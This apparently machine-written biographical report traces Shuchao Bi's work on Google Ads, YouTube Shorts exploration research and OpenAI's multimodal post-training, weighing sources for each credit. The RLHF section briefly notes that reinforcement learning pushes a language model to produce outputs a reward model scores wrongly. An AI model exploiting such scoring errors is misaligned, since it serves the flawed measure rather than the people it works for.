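# Shuchao Bi's career at Google, YouTube Shorts, OpenAI and Meta

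## Education, early work at Google and the ideas needed to follow the career

Shuchao Bi is an artificial intelligence researcher who trained as a mathematician. At Google and its subsidiary YouTube, Bi worked on software that chooses which advertisements and videos to show people. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Bi moved to training models that handle images and sound as well as text. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, hired Bi on 27 June 2025 for its new superintelligence team, as Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*.

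Most of the earlier dates in this outline come from IQ.wiki, an online biographical directory.

| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2007 | Zhejiang University | Undergraduate student of mathematics |
| 2007–2012 | University of California, Berkeley | Graduate student and mathematics instructor |
| 2013–2019 | Google | Tech lead manager, working on Google Ads |
| 2019–2024 | YouTube | Director of engineering, head of Shorts discovery |
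| 2024–2025 | OpenAI | Head of post-training for multimodal models |
| From June 2025 | Meta | Researcher, Meta Superintelligence Labs |

### Education and internships

Bi took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Zhejiang University in China, then a master's in statistics and a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley. IQ.wiki is the only source for the subjects and the Berkeley degrees. There is better evidence that Bi attended Zhejiang. Columbia Engineering's *Exploring the Past — and Future — of AI* reports that when Bi lectured at Columbia University in June 2025, the computer scientist Zhou Yu introduced Bi as a former Zhejiang classmate. The article also confirms that Bi was an engineering director at Google and a researcher at OpenAI, but it does not mention Berkeley.

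From 2007 to 2012 Bi taught undergraduate mathematics at Berkeley as a graduate student instructor, the university's title for graduate students who teach. The outline's date of about 2007 for the end of his Zhejiang years is based on that starting date. A second directory, The Org's *Shuchao Bi*, also lists the teaching post, but without dates. Because only graduate students hold the post, the listing is some indirect evidence for his Berkeley degrees.

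Bi did two finance internships during the same period, at Bloomberg in 2011 and at the bank Credit Suisse in 2012. IQ.wiki describes the work as derivative pricing and statistical arbitrage, without separating it by firm. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, and pricing one means estimating what an uncertain future payment is worth today. Statistical arbitrage is trading on patterns in past prices, for instance when two shares that usually move together drift apart. The Org also lists the Credit Suisse internship, with the title quantitative strategist. The Bloomberg internship appears only on IQ.wiki.

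IQ.wiki has errors that make it fair to doubt as a single source. It dates the launch of Meta Superintelligence Labs to June 2024, a year too early, and describes Bi's OpenAI job in the present tense on a page that also has Bi at Meta. The Google years can be checked against the speaker's biography in Columbia University's *Distinguished Lecture* (2025). It gives Bi 11 years at Google before OpenAI, which fits 2013 to 2024, and places the start of YouTube Shorts six years before the lecture, which fits a move to YouTube in 2019. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because speakers often supply such biographies themselves and directories often copy from profiles that people write about themselves.

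### Predicting clicks for Google Ads

According to IQ.wiki, Bi worked at Google from 2013 to 2019 as a tech lead manager, someone who both directs a team's technical work and manages its members, and developed deep learning models to improve the performance of Google Ads. The Org confirms the title but not the advertising work. IQ.wiki names no particular model, paper or result, and "performance" could mean many things in an advertising business, so its account doesn't support crediting Bi with any specific Google advertising system.

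Suppose someone searches for running shoes, and several advertisers want the slot above the results. Each has set the most it will pay for a click. Google earns nothing if the searcher ignores the ad, so it values each ad at the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. An ad with a $2 bid and a 1% click rate is worth an expected 2 cents each time it appears. A rival ad with a $1 bid and a 3% click rate is worth 3 cents, so it wins the slot with half the bid.

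In the textbook version of this auction, the winner pays just enough to keep the slot. The loser's score was 2 cents and the winner's ad gets 0.03 clicks per showing, so the winner pays 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 67 cents a click. Google's formula also includes minimum prices and the quality of the page the ad links to, but it uses the predicted click rate in the same way.

Advertisers supply the bids, but a model has to predict the click rates, and its errors cost money. If the model predicts a 2% click rate for the first ad when the true rate is 1%, the ad's score doubles to 4 cents and it wins the slot at a price of $1.50 a click. People still click only 1% of the time, so Google collects 1.5 cents per showing instead of the 2 cents it would have collected with the right prediction, and the searcher sees the less interesting ad. The model still put the two ads in the right order by click rate,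 since 2% is less than 3%, but an auction also requires the predicted rates to match the rates at which people really click, a property called calibration.

A click model learns from a record of past showings, each marked with a click or no click. For every showing it outputs a probability p of a click. The training penalty is −log p if the person clicked and −log(1 − p) if not, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. If the true click rate is q, the average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q.

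The penalty changes little around that point, though. For the ad that people click 3% of the time, the average penalty is about 0.135 (using natural logarithms) with the right prediction and about 0.148 with a prediction of 1%. So an error of a factor of three, easily enough to lose the auction above, raises the penalty by only about a tenth. This is one reason advertising teams work hard for improvements that look tiny.

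A deep learning model for predicting ad clicks turns each ad, search term and page into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through several layers of calculations. Training adjusts both the embeddings and the calculations, so that ads which attract similar people end up with similar numbers, and the model can learn useful combinations of inputs that nobody listed. In older click models, engineers designed many of the inputs by hand, such as a flag for "sports ad shown to a person who recently searched for shoes". According to Columbia Engineering, Bi described machine learning in the 2025 lecture as building "a system with minimal human priors" and letting it learn from data. Priors are assumptions that the designers put in beforehand.

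Advertisers may want a sale rather than just a click. A shop that makes $40 on each sale and sells to one in twenty people who click breaks even at $2 a click. Estimating the share of clicks that lead to a sale is a similar prediction problem, and it is unclear from the available accounts which of these problems Bi's models addressed.

### How a recommender chooses videos

In 2019 Bi moved to YouTube, where he later led discovery for Shorts, its short-video product. A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user. This involves a prediction problem similar to the one in advertising, but without bids and with far more candidates. No service can run a large model over every video it holds each time someone opens the app, so services usually narrow the candidates in stages, starting with methods that need little computation and using more demanding ones once few candidates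 remain.

Retrieval cuts the whole collection down to perhaps hundreds or thousands of videos. A common method gives every viewer and every video an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and looks for videos whose embeddings closely match the viewer's. If embeddings had only two numbers, roughly "cooking" and "football", a viewer at (0.9, 0.2) and a cooking video at (0.8, 0.1) would have a match score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A football video at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.27 for the same viewer. Real embeddings have many more numbers, most of which have no meaning that a person could name. The method is fast because the system can compute the video embeddings in advance and then search them for close matches without checking every one.

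Ranking scores and orders the short list. With fewer videos to score, the model can use much more information, such as what the viewer has watched in the last few minutes. It usually predicts several things at once: whether the viewer will finish the video, like it, share it or swipe it away. The company then has to decide how much weight to give each prediction. Suppose video A has a 70% chance of a full viewing and a 2% chance of a share, while video B has 55% and 6%. If a share counts as much as two full viewings, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.67. If it counts as much as five, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.85, so B now ranks first even though the predictions haven't changed. What makes a good recommendation therefore depends not only on accurate predictions but also on what the company wants from its viewers, which guides its choice of weights.

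Scoring videos one at a time can produce a poor feed. If the ten best-scoring videos all come from one cook, few people want to watch them in a row. The last stage, packing, assembles the final sequence. It can space out videos from the same creator, mix subjects and reserve places for videos that the ranking model would have ranked lower.

### How developers train language and multimodal models

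Readers need to know how developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to understand Bi's title at OpenAI, head of post-training for multimodal models.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from those before it. The penalty is the same as in the click model, −log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, but there are now many thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. The resulting model is very good at continuing text, but that doesn't make it a useful assistant. For example, it may follow a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would.

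Post-training is the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, or an agent that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It often begins with good example replies that people write or select. The model learns to predict these the same way it learned to predict other text. This works, but writing excellent replies is slow, and imitation gives the model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

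Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model without example answers. The model produces several outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the better ones more likely. A simple version of the method compares each score with the average. If three attempts at a question score 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so training makes the first attempt less likely, leaves the second alone and makes the third more likely. Over many questions, the model's outputs shift towards whatever earns a high score.

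In mathematics, a program can score an attempt by comparing the final answer with the right one, and in programming it can run tests. No such check exists for a request such as "explain this letter from my landlord", and people are too slow to judge millions of attempts. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and training fits these numbers so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal numbers mean even odds, a lead of one point means that about 73% of raters should choose A, and a lead of two points means that about 88% should. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of attempts without the raters. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning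 from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model resembles a click model in advertising. Both learn from recorded human choices to predict new ones, and another process then acts on the predictions. Both can fail when those choices are poor guides to quality. People may click on a headline and regret it, and raters may prefer a long, confident reply to a short, correct one. RL makes this worse because it trains the language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it has scored wrongly. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the score as the language model drifts from its behaviour before RL. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't correct the reward model, so developers also keep collecting new judgements on the newly trained model's outputs.

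A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images and audio. One common design cuts a picture into small squares and a recording into short slices, then turns each piece into an embedding the same length as a word's. The model can then process a photograph and a question about it as one sequence. Some models take in pictures or sound but reply only in text, while others also produce pictures or sound.

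Post-training also works for such models, but it is somewhat harder. Suppose raters compare two descriptions of a sales chart, one fluent but with a wrong figure and the other clumsy but accurate. A reward model that receives only the text cannot determine which is accurate, so it also needs the chart and must read it correctly. With speech, two replies can use the same words but differ in pace or tone, which raters can hear but a written transcript leaves out.

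## YouTube Shorts and research on recommending unfamiliar videos

### The Shorts role and the "co-founder" question

As head of discovery for YouTube Shorts from 2019 to 2024, Bi oversaw the engineering of its ranking, recommendation and video-understanding systems, according to IQ.wiki. Shorts viewers swipe from one video to the next instead of picking from a list, so the recommender selects most of what they watch.

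Google advertised what appears to be the same post as *Engineering Director, YouTube Shorts Discovery*. According to the advertisement, the director leads a team of engineers, has to increase the numbers of active viewers and creators, and manages the use of YouTube's computing hardware. The technical problems listed include exploration, which means showing people uncertain options to learn about those options. The advertisement describes what Google wanted from a director but doesn't document what Bi did.

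Accounts differ on Bi's role in Shorts. Columbia Engineering says Bi "co-founded" it, IQ.wiki says Bi "co-led" its development, and The Org says only that Bi led the Discovery team. A co-founder would have been there at the start and helped decide to build the product. Co-leading its development would include work on the camera and editing tools as well as the feed, while leading Discovery means running the recommender.

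YouTube introduced Shorts as an early test in India, with videos of up to 15 seconds. Its announcement credits "our team" and names no founders. Chris Jaffe, a vice-president of product management, wrote the announcement, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube to launch TikTok rival Shorts, rolls out beta in India*. Google's *Two years of YouTube Shorts* (2022) dates the test to September 2020.

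At least one other person, Todd Sherman, makes a similar claim. YouTube describes him as the former product lead for Shorts, and he uses the title "founding Product Manager for Shorts" in a profile on The Juice's *How the YouTube Shorts Algorithm Works IN 2023*, where he counts recommendations and infrastructure as part of that work. Both claims could be true, since a product developed inside a company has no legal founders and many people can say they helped start it. Bi moved to YouTube in 2019, a year before the Indian test, so his early involvement is plausible. But the word "co-founded" comes from a university's write-up of Bi's own lecture, and nothing from YouTube confirms it. The Discovery role is better supported, because two directories list it and Google had a post by that name.

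### The feedback loop

Three research papers from 2024 list Bi as a co-author. Two of them report live tests on an unnamed short-form video platform with billions of users. This is very probably YouTube Shorts, since their authors worked at Google and Shorts is Google's short-form platform.

Both papers address a weakness of recommenders that learn from how viewers react to their recommendations. Suppose a new viewer happens to finish three cooking videos. The recommender predicts that more cooking videos will do well, shows them, and records that the viewer finished some. It now has a lot of evidence about the viewer's interest in cooking and none about astronomy, because it never showed the viewer an astronomy video. This narrowing is called a feedback loop. It also affects new videos, which get weak scores because they have no record. Few people then see them, so they never get the reactions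 that might have raised their scores.

Exploration can break the loop by introducing viewers to new subjects or by finding an audience for videos that are new or little watched. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the second approach. Bi is one of its fifteen authors. The paper starts from the problem that exploration tends to reduce viewing in the short term, because unproven videos are on average less appealing than proven ones. A company therefore needs evidence that it will benefit later.

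### Measuring what exploration is worth

Companies usually judge a change to a recommender with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign viewers to two groups, give one group the changed system and compare how the groups behave. But in a test of exploration, both groups draw on the same collection of videos. Suppose the changed system shows a guitar teacher's first video to enough people to earn 200 likes. The recommender now has good evidence about that video and starts showing it to the other group too. Both groups enjoy the discovery, but only the first group was shown the weaker videos that the system also tried, so exploration looks like a pure loss.

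Scale is also a problem. If 5% of viewers explore the entire collection, an unknown video gets about a twentieth of the extra showings it would get if everyone took part, which is too few for most videos to become popular.

Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the viewers. One group, with 5% of viewers, can see only 5% of the videos, and a second group of the same size can see only a different 5%. One group's discoveries don't affect the other, and the ratio of viewers to videos is the same as in a full launch. The researchers often put all of a creator's videos in the same set, so that success with one group doesn't help the creator with the other.

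Their measure, the discoverable corpus, is the number of videos that receive more than a chosen number of positive interactions within a chosen period. Counting starts only after a video's exploration ends, which happens once it reaches a set number of positive interactions and no longer gets reserved slots. Otherwise, the measure would partly reflect the showings that videos received during exploration. To count at the lowest threshold, a video must earn another 100 positive interactions while competing with other videos for ordinary slots.

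In the main test, one group had the normal recommender. The other had the same recommender with some places in the feed reserved for new or little-watched videos similar to ones the viewer had watched before.

| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
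| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

A large gain at 100 interactions is not very surprising, since the normal system reserved no places for obscure videos. The three-month results are more informative because the gain stayed at about half up to 10 million interactions. It should have shrunk as the threshold rose if the reserved places had mostly helped mediocre videos. The seven-day gap between the groups also widened during the test, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploration group making more videos that found an audience. They give percentages without the underlying counts, so the number of videos behind the gain at 10 million is unknown.

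Having more successful videos is good for creators, but it doesn't show that viewers are better off. To test whether they are, the researchers ran a four-week experiment with 5% of traffic in each group, hiding a random share of the collection from each viewer in one group. Each viewer's hidden videos stayed the same throughout but differed from other viewers', so no video disappeared altogether. The system also fetched extra candidates to replace the hidden ones. To hide 20% of the collection, a retrieval method that normally returned 100 videos would return 125, leaving about 100 for the ranking model to score.

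The number of satisfied daily users fell, as estimated by a model that predicts how people would answer a satisfaction survey. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in the discoverable corpus. Su and colleagues infer that enlarging the corpus would satisfy more users.

This is the weakest step in the researchers' argument. Hiding videos at random removes some that a viewer would have liked best, whereas exploration adds videos to a feed that may already hold more good ones than the viewer has time to watch. The researchers warn that the relationship may hold only over a certain range and that the benefit could level off.

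A separate three-month test, described in an appendix, gives more direct evidence of a benefit to viewers. The researchers trained one ranking model on records from viewers who had received exploration and another on records from viewers who hadn't, then ran both in the same recommender with exploration turned off. Viewers were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploration records, and its advantage kept growing. This fits the feedback-loop explanation, because the models differed only in their training data.

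### Neural linear bandits

Reserved places go to new and little-watched videos even when the ranking model can already predict well how people will react to them. The second half of the paper tests the neural linear bandit, a method that explores according to the model's uncertainty. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts has to spend some money to find out which pays best.

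The ranking model in this test predicts whether a viewer will finish a video. Its last layer turns each pairing of a viewer and a video into a list of 128 numbers, φ. Multiplying these by learned weights β and adding them up gives a score, φᵀβ. A normal ranking system sorts the videos by that score. The bandit draws a score at random from a bell curve centred on φᵀβ, with variance

σ²φᵀΣ⁻¹φ,

and sorts the videos by the scores it has drawn. The constant σ² sets the overall amount of randomness. The matrix Σ is a running record of past showings, each of which adds its own φφᵀ. When the system has shown many similar pairings, Σ is large in that direction, its inverse is small, and the drawn score stays close to the prediction.

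Suppose φ has only two numbers and Σ = diag(100, 2), a matrix with 100 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. About 100 showings of one kind of video and 2 of another would produce this matrix. A familiar video with φ = (1, 0) then has variance σ²/100, while a rarely seen one with φ = (0, 1) has variance σ²/2, which is fifty times as large.

For example, if σ² is 1 and the model scores the familiar video at 1.0 and the rare one at 0.5, a normal system would put the familiar video first every time. With random draws, the rare one comes first about 24% of the time. If the system shows videos like it 98 more times and its predicted score stays at 0.5, its variance also falls to 0.01, and it comes first only about once in 5,000 draws. The method therefore gives unfamiliar videos a chance to rank first, but rarely ranks them first after more showings if their predicted scores stay low. Purely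 random exploration would keep testing videos whose scores the model can already predict well.

Inverting Σ after every showing would take too much computation at YouTube's scale, so the system keeps adding to Σ during training but inverts it only once per training run. The researchers set σ² to 10 after comparing the bandit's uncertainty with the disagreement among five versions of the ranking model. The resulting uncertainty estimates look sensible, since they were higher for newer videos (a rank correlation of −0.35 with age) and less popular ones (−0.26 with popularity), and had almost no relation to how active the viewer was.

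Su and colleagues ran the bandit for six weeks against the normal ranking model, with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Positive feedback on fresh videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were. Each user gave positive feedback on 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. Ordinary A/B tests like this one tend to hide the benefits of exploration, so a gain in satisfaction is a fairly strong result. The researchers suggest that viewers discovered new interests, and that people who watch short videos like fresh ones.

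In another test that split both videos and viewers, the bandit enlarged the discoverable corpus by 5.33% at 100 interactions and 5.66% at 1,000, over seven days. These gains were far smaller than those from the reserved places. But the bandit doesn't guarantee that any video will be shown, and it changes only the prediction of whether the viewer will finish. Su and colleagues leave open how to explore when a recommender combines several predictions, as most now do.

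### Using a language model to suggest new interests

The bandit can learn about an unfamiliar subject only by showing it to people. A large language model already has general knowledge about how subjects relate. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used that knowledge to choose new subjects for viewers in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. Bi is one of the paper's twelve authors.

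A language model can't replace the recommender because it has no information about newly uploaded videos, and running it for every request would be too slow and expensive for a platform that has to respond in about a tenth of a second. The researchers avoided both problems by using the model to choose among subjects in advance.

The researchers first computed an embedding of 256 numbers for each video from its title, hashtags, images and sound. An algorithm then grouped similar videos into clusters that received roughly equal traffic. At the level of detail the researchers chose, there were 761 clusters, each with a set of keywords. The model receives the keywords of two clusters from which a viewer has watched videos and generates the keywords of a new one. In the paper's example, the first two clusters are about buses and tropical fruit, and the new one is about sharks and the ocean.

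The model, Google's Gemini Pro, needed some further training, or fine-tuning, for this. The researchers collected about 250,000 cases in which a viewer had gone from two clusters to an unfamiliar third one and responded well. For each of the 761 possible destinations, they kept the ten most common starting pairs, which made 7,610 examples spread evenly across the destinations. When they drew 7,610 examples at random instead, the trained model kept suggesting a few dominant clusters, so the training data had reintroduced the feedback loop.

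After about 2,000 training steps, more than 99% of the model's answers exactly matched one of the existing clusters. Its ability to predict viewers' real moves in a separate test set peaked at about 3,000 steps, so the researchers stopped there. The model did much worse on the test set than on its training examples. Wang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that it relied on general knowledge rather than memorised moves. One would also expect the same gap from a model that isn't very good at guessing what people will like next, and only the live tests can distinguish between these explanations.

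The 761 clusters form 761 × 761 = 579,121 possible pairs. The researchers ran the model on all of them in a few hours and stored the answers in a table. When someone opens the app, the system samples two videos they watched in the last 30 days, finds the videos' clusters and looks up the suggested cluster for that pair. A conventional recommender then picks videos from that cluster only. For a viewer of buses and fruit, for example, the language model might suggest the ocean, and the recommender would pick the ocean videos that suit that viewer.

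In live tests, the method showed viewers more videos from clusters they had never interacted with than any existing system in the comparison did. Viewers liked its choices better than those of existing exploration systems, and about as much as those of systems that recommend familiar kinds of videos. More people watched videos from many different clusters within a week. Total watch time and the number of users who watched for at least ten minutes also rose. The paper plots these gains on charts but doesn't give exact figures in the text or the dates of the tests, so it supports the claim that the method worked, but not an estimate of how much it added. The researchers leave long-term effects to future work.

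By 2026 some of the same researchers had moved away from the table. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that two recent videos are a poor guide to someone's long-term interests and that a few hundred fixed clusters are too coarse. Using three clusters per viewer instead of two would also expand the table to about 441 million combinations. In their system, a small model writes a description of each viewer's interests, along with some new ones to try. It does this in the background, and the system stores the result for the viewer's next visit. The small model, a version of Gemini Nano, learned the task from the outputs of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

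Bi is not an author of this paper, and its tests may not involve Shorts. It describes the platform as a commercial video platform with billions of users, but not as short-form. In a live test of more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. These gains are small, but the system was already heavily optimised.

The same test shows that the feedback loop is hard to remove. Videos chosen for new interests were shown 40.91% less often than videos chosen for established ones, because the ranking stage still filtered more of them out. When they were shown, viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them. The researchers took this as evidence that the ranking models undervalue unfamiliar subjects. Part of the higher viewing rate may instead come from the stricter filtering, which lets through only the most promising videos.

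### Co-authors and credit

The third paper Bi co-wrote, *Cluster Anchor Regularization to Alleviate Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2024), is the source of the clustering procedure that produced the 761 clusters. The references in *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations* (2026) list the paper's eleven authors.

Minmin Chen and Ed Chi, listed under Google DeepMind on the two exploration papers, co-wrote all three papers. Haokai Lu, also of DeepMind, and Lexi Baugher of Google co-wrote both exploration papers. Chen and Chi had already published on exploration in recommenders in 2021, and they and Lu also co-wrote the 2026 paper. This line of research therefore began before Bi's papers and continued after Bi left Google.

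Bi is listed tenth of fifteen authors on the first exploration paper and ninth of twelve on the second, which marks only Jianling Wang and Haokai Lu as equal contributors. The author lists do not show what each person did. Someone in Bi's position could have been listed for proposing ideas, supervising the engineers, or making it possible to run the tests on a live platform.

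## OpenAI, multimodal post-training and GPT-4o's voice mode

Bi left YouTube for OpenAI in 2024. IQ.wiki lists his title as "Head of Post-training for Multimodal models" and his starting month as May, but no other source confirms the month. He was still at OpenAI when he lectured at Columbia on 12 June 2025, and Meta hired him two weeks later. If he started in May, he was at OpenAI for about 13 months.

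Other sources describe the job differently. The Org lists Bi as a "Research Scientist Manager", while Columbia University called Bi a researcher focused on multimodal models and reinforcement learning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a staff memo that Fortune published in full that Bi had "led multimodal post-training at OpenAI". These descriptions are compatible because a research manager can head a team and still do research. But Zuckerberg was presenting a new hire, and IQ.wiki may rely on a profile that Bi wrote, so neither is independent evidence of how senior the post was.

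According to an undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist*, people in multimodal post-training worked on Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature that lets users talk with GPT-4o. They also worked on large-scale RL for multimodal models, reasoning about space and time, and small models that keep most of the abilities of larger ones. IQ.wiki also lists work on models that control robots, which the advertisement doesn't mention.

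### From a chain of models to one model

ChatGPT's first voice mode used three models in a row. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The delays add up, so if each step takes half a second, the user waits a second and a half. The chain also loses information such as tone. The language model receives the same two words whether someone says "I'm fine" cheerfully or through tears. It also can't laugh or whisper in reply unless the developers give it a way to pass such instructions to the third model.

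GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single neural network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities and risks, GPT-4o can respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds and takes 320 milliseconds on average. People take about as long to answer each other in conversation.

Training one network also means the reply can depend on anything in the recording. In the chain, the speech recogniser was trained only to get the words right, so it could leave out a sigh. In the service OpenAI offered to outside developers, a separate model, Whisper, still transcribed the user's speech, but GPT-4o worked directly from the audio, as an OpenAI employee told developers in a question session. A mistake in the transcript therefore didn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o had made the same mistake.

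### What post-training has to teach a speaking model

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. This is probably to be expected of a model that has learned to continue recordings, because the next voice in a recorded conversation is often the other person's.

OpenAI used two methods to restrict GPT-4o to a few approved voices, which the company had created with actors. Each post-training conversation began with instructions that included a sample of an approved voice, and the model learned to reply in that voice. A separate classifier checks the audio as GPT-4o produces it and stops the output if the voice doesn't match.

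In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation, though it may have missed small ones. About 96% of its alarms were correct in English and 95% in other languages. The rest were false alarms, which end conversations unnecessarily.

The model also had to learn which questions about a speaker to answer. It should refuse to name a person from the sound of their voice, even a celebrity, but it may say that "four score and seven years ago" comes from Abraham Lincoln. It should refuse to guess how intelligent a speaker is. If someone asks about an accent, it should answer with a hedge, for example that the speaker sounds British. OpenAI compared an early version with the one it released:

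| Behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers permitted questions about who is speaking | 70% | 83% |
| Handles questions about a speaker's traits correctly | 60% | 84% |

The first two rows need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. Post-training improved both scores, but the released model still failed on about one in six permitted questions.

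For most other harmful requests, OpenAI found that refusals learned in text carried over to speech. The model avoided unsafe replies in 95% of text tests and 93% of audio tests. For the audio tests, OpenAI converted written prompts into synthetic speech, played them to the model and scored transcripts of its replies. This let OpenAI reuse many existing tests, but it acknowledged that the synthetic speech had no background noise or other voices, and that a transcript can't show whether a reply sounded threatening. It also saw anecdotal signs that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable, so the 93% figure may overstate its safety in ordinary use.

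OpenAI also tested whether accents affected the model's performance. It asked general-knowledge and common-sense questions in three of its own synthetic voices and in 27 English-speaking voices from many countries. The model did slightly worse with the more varied voices, but the difference wasn't significant.

Turn-taking and tone are harder to score. A speaking model has to distinguish a pause for thought from the end of a turn, and stop when someone interrupts. OpenAI credits three people with leading the work on interruptions, but it published no measure of how well the model handled them or how suitable its tone was. It said that GPT-4o lets people interrupt at any time, which would be odd between humans, and that extended use might affect social norms.

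Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tested GPT-Live early, reported that OpenAI had replaced the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode with it. The new model can keep talking while it passes a hard question to GPT-5.5 in the background. OpenAI described its earlier voice systems as "turn-based" and wrote that they couldn't meet its needs, which suggests turn-taking had remained a limitation.

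### Did Bi co-create GPT-4o's voice mode?

In the memo, Zuckerberg called Bi "co-creator of GPT-4o voice mode and o4-mini". The voice mode credit is hard to reconcile with the dates. Bi reportedly joined OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, according to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki. Outside testers had been trying versions of the model since early March, and the first of those could already take in speech and reply in speech, so the central technical step came before Bi arrived.

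OpenAI's system card, dated 8 August 2024, lists contributors by role at the end, and Bi is not among them. The leads for audio post-training are Alexander Kirillov, James Betker and Yu Zhang. Kirillov is also the lead for multimodal post-training as a whole, the job Bi held from May according to IQ.wiki. Perhaps Bi took over that work later, or perhaps IQ.wiki applied his last title to his whole time at OpenAI.

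The card's lists do include the four other new hires whom Zuckerberg's memo credited with work on GPT-4o: Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu.

The credit makes more sense for the voice product that followed. In August 2024 Advanced Voice Mode was still in a limited trial, and OpenAI kept improving the model behind it. According to the job advertisement, that work was part of multimodal post-training, so if Bi led the team, he probably had a substantial part in what most users eventually heard. It would be more accurate to call him a leader of later work on the voice mode than its "co-creator", and even that depends on Zuckerberg and IQ.wiki being right about his job.

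### o4-mini

Zuckerberg's claim that Bi co-created o4-mini has better support. OpenAI (2025) released o4-mini with a larger model, o3, on 16 April 2025 and named Bi among the contributors. But it published one alphabetical list for both models, with hundreds of names and no roles. Zuckerberg also credited several other new hires with o4-mini, so "co-creator" can't mean that Bi was one of only two or three inventors.

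o4-mini was a reasoning model that OpenAI made small so that it would be fast and cheap. OpenAI used RL to teach both models when to use tools as well as how. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers below 1,000 meet some condition. The model can write a short program, receive the output and continue reasoning from it. If the final answer is correct, RL makes the whole sequence more likely, including the decision to write a program. After many problems, the model tends to use a tool where doing so has led to correct answers.

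The two models were also OpenAI's first to use images within their reasoning. Earlier models could take in a photograph at the start and then reason about it in words, but o3 and o4-mini could also rotate an upside-down photograph of a whiteboard, zoom in on a faint figure and continue reasoning from the new image. The advertisement lists this kind of work under multimodal post-training, along with making small models good at multimodal tasks. Bi's team may well have contributed, but OpenAI hasn't said who did what.

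When it could run Python code, o4-mini correctly answered 99.5% of questions on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, in a single attempt. When OpenAI took the most common answer from eight attempts at each question, all the answers were correct. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam much easier. For example, many questions ask for a count, which a program can often find by trying every case.

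o4-mini was soon out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), from August of that year, describes a single system that can reply quickly or think for longer as the question requires. OpenAI had announced in April that it would merge its reasoning models with its general ones in this way, and it has released several stronger models since.

### Colleagues at OpenAI

Several people who worked on the same models as Bi also moved to Meta in mid-2025. The table compares the roles in Zuckerberg's memo with OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o, for o3 and o4-mini, and for o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI sorted the o1 researchers by level of contribution.

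| Researcher | Work at OpenAI, according to Zuckerberg | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuchao Bi | Led multimodal post-training | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Jiahui Yu | Led the perception team | Joint lead, visual perception | Contributor | Listed |
| Hongyu Ren | Led a post-training group | Core contributor | Foundational contributor | Listed |
| Shengjia Zhao | Led synthetic data | Core contributor | Foundational contributor | Listed |
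| Trapit Bansal | Pioneered RL on chains of reasoning | Not listed | Foundational contributor | Listed |
| Ji Lin | Helped build several models | Core contributor | Not listed | Listed |

Yu's team worked on how models interpret images, and a multimodal post-training team would build on that work. Ren's work was closest to Bi's in method, and Zuckerberg credited Ren with six models, including o3 and o4-mini. Zhao's field was synthetic data, which is training examples produced by models rather than by people. OpenAI's lists show which projects these researchers shared, but not who reported to whom or how closely any of them worked with Bi.

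Bi's absence from the o1 credits is less surprising than his absence from GPT-4o's. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a few months after he reportedly joined, and others had developed its central method.

### The Columbia lecture

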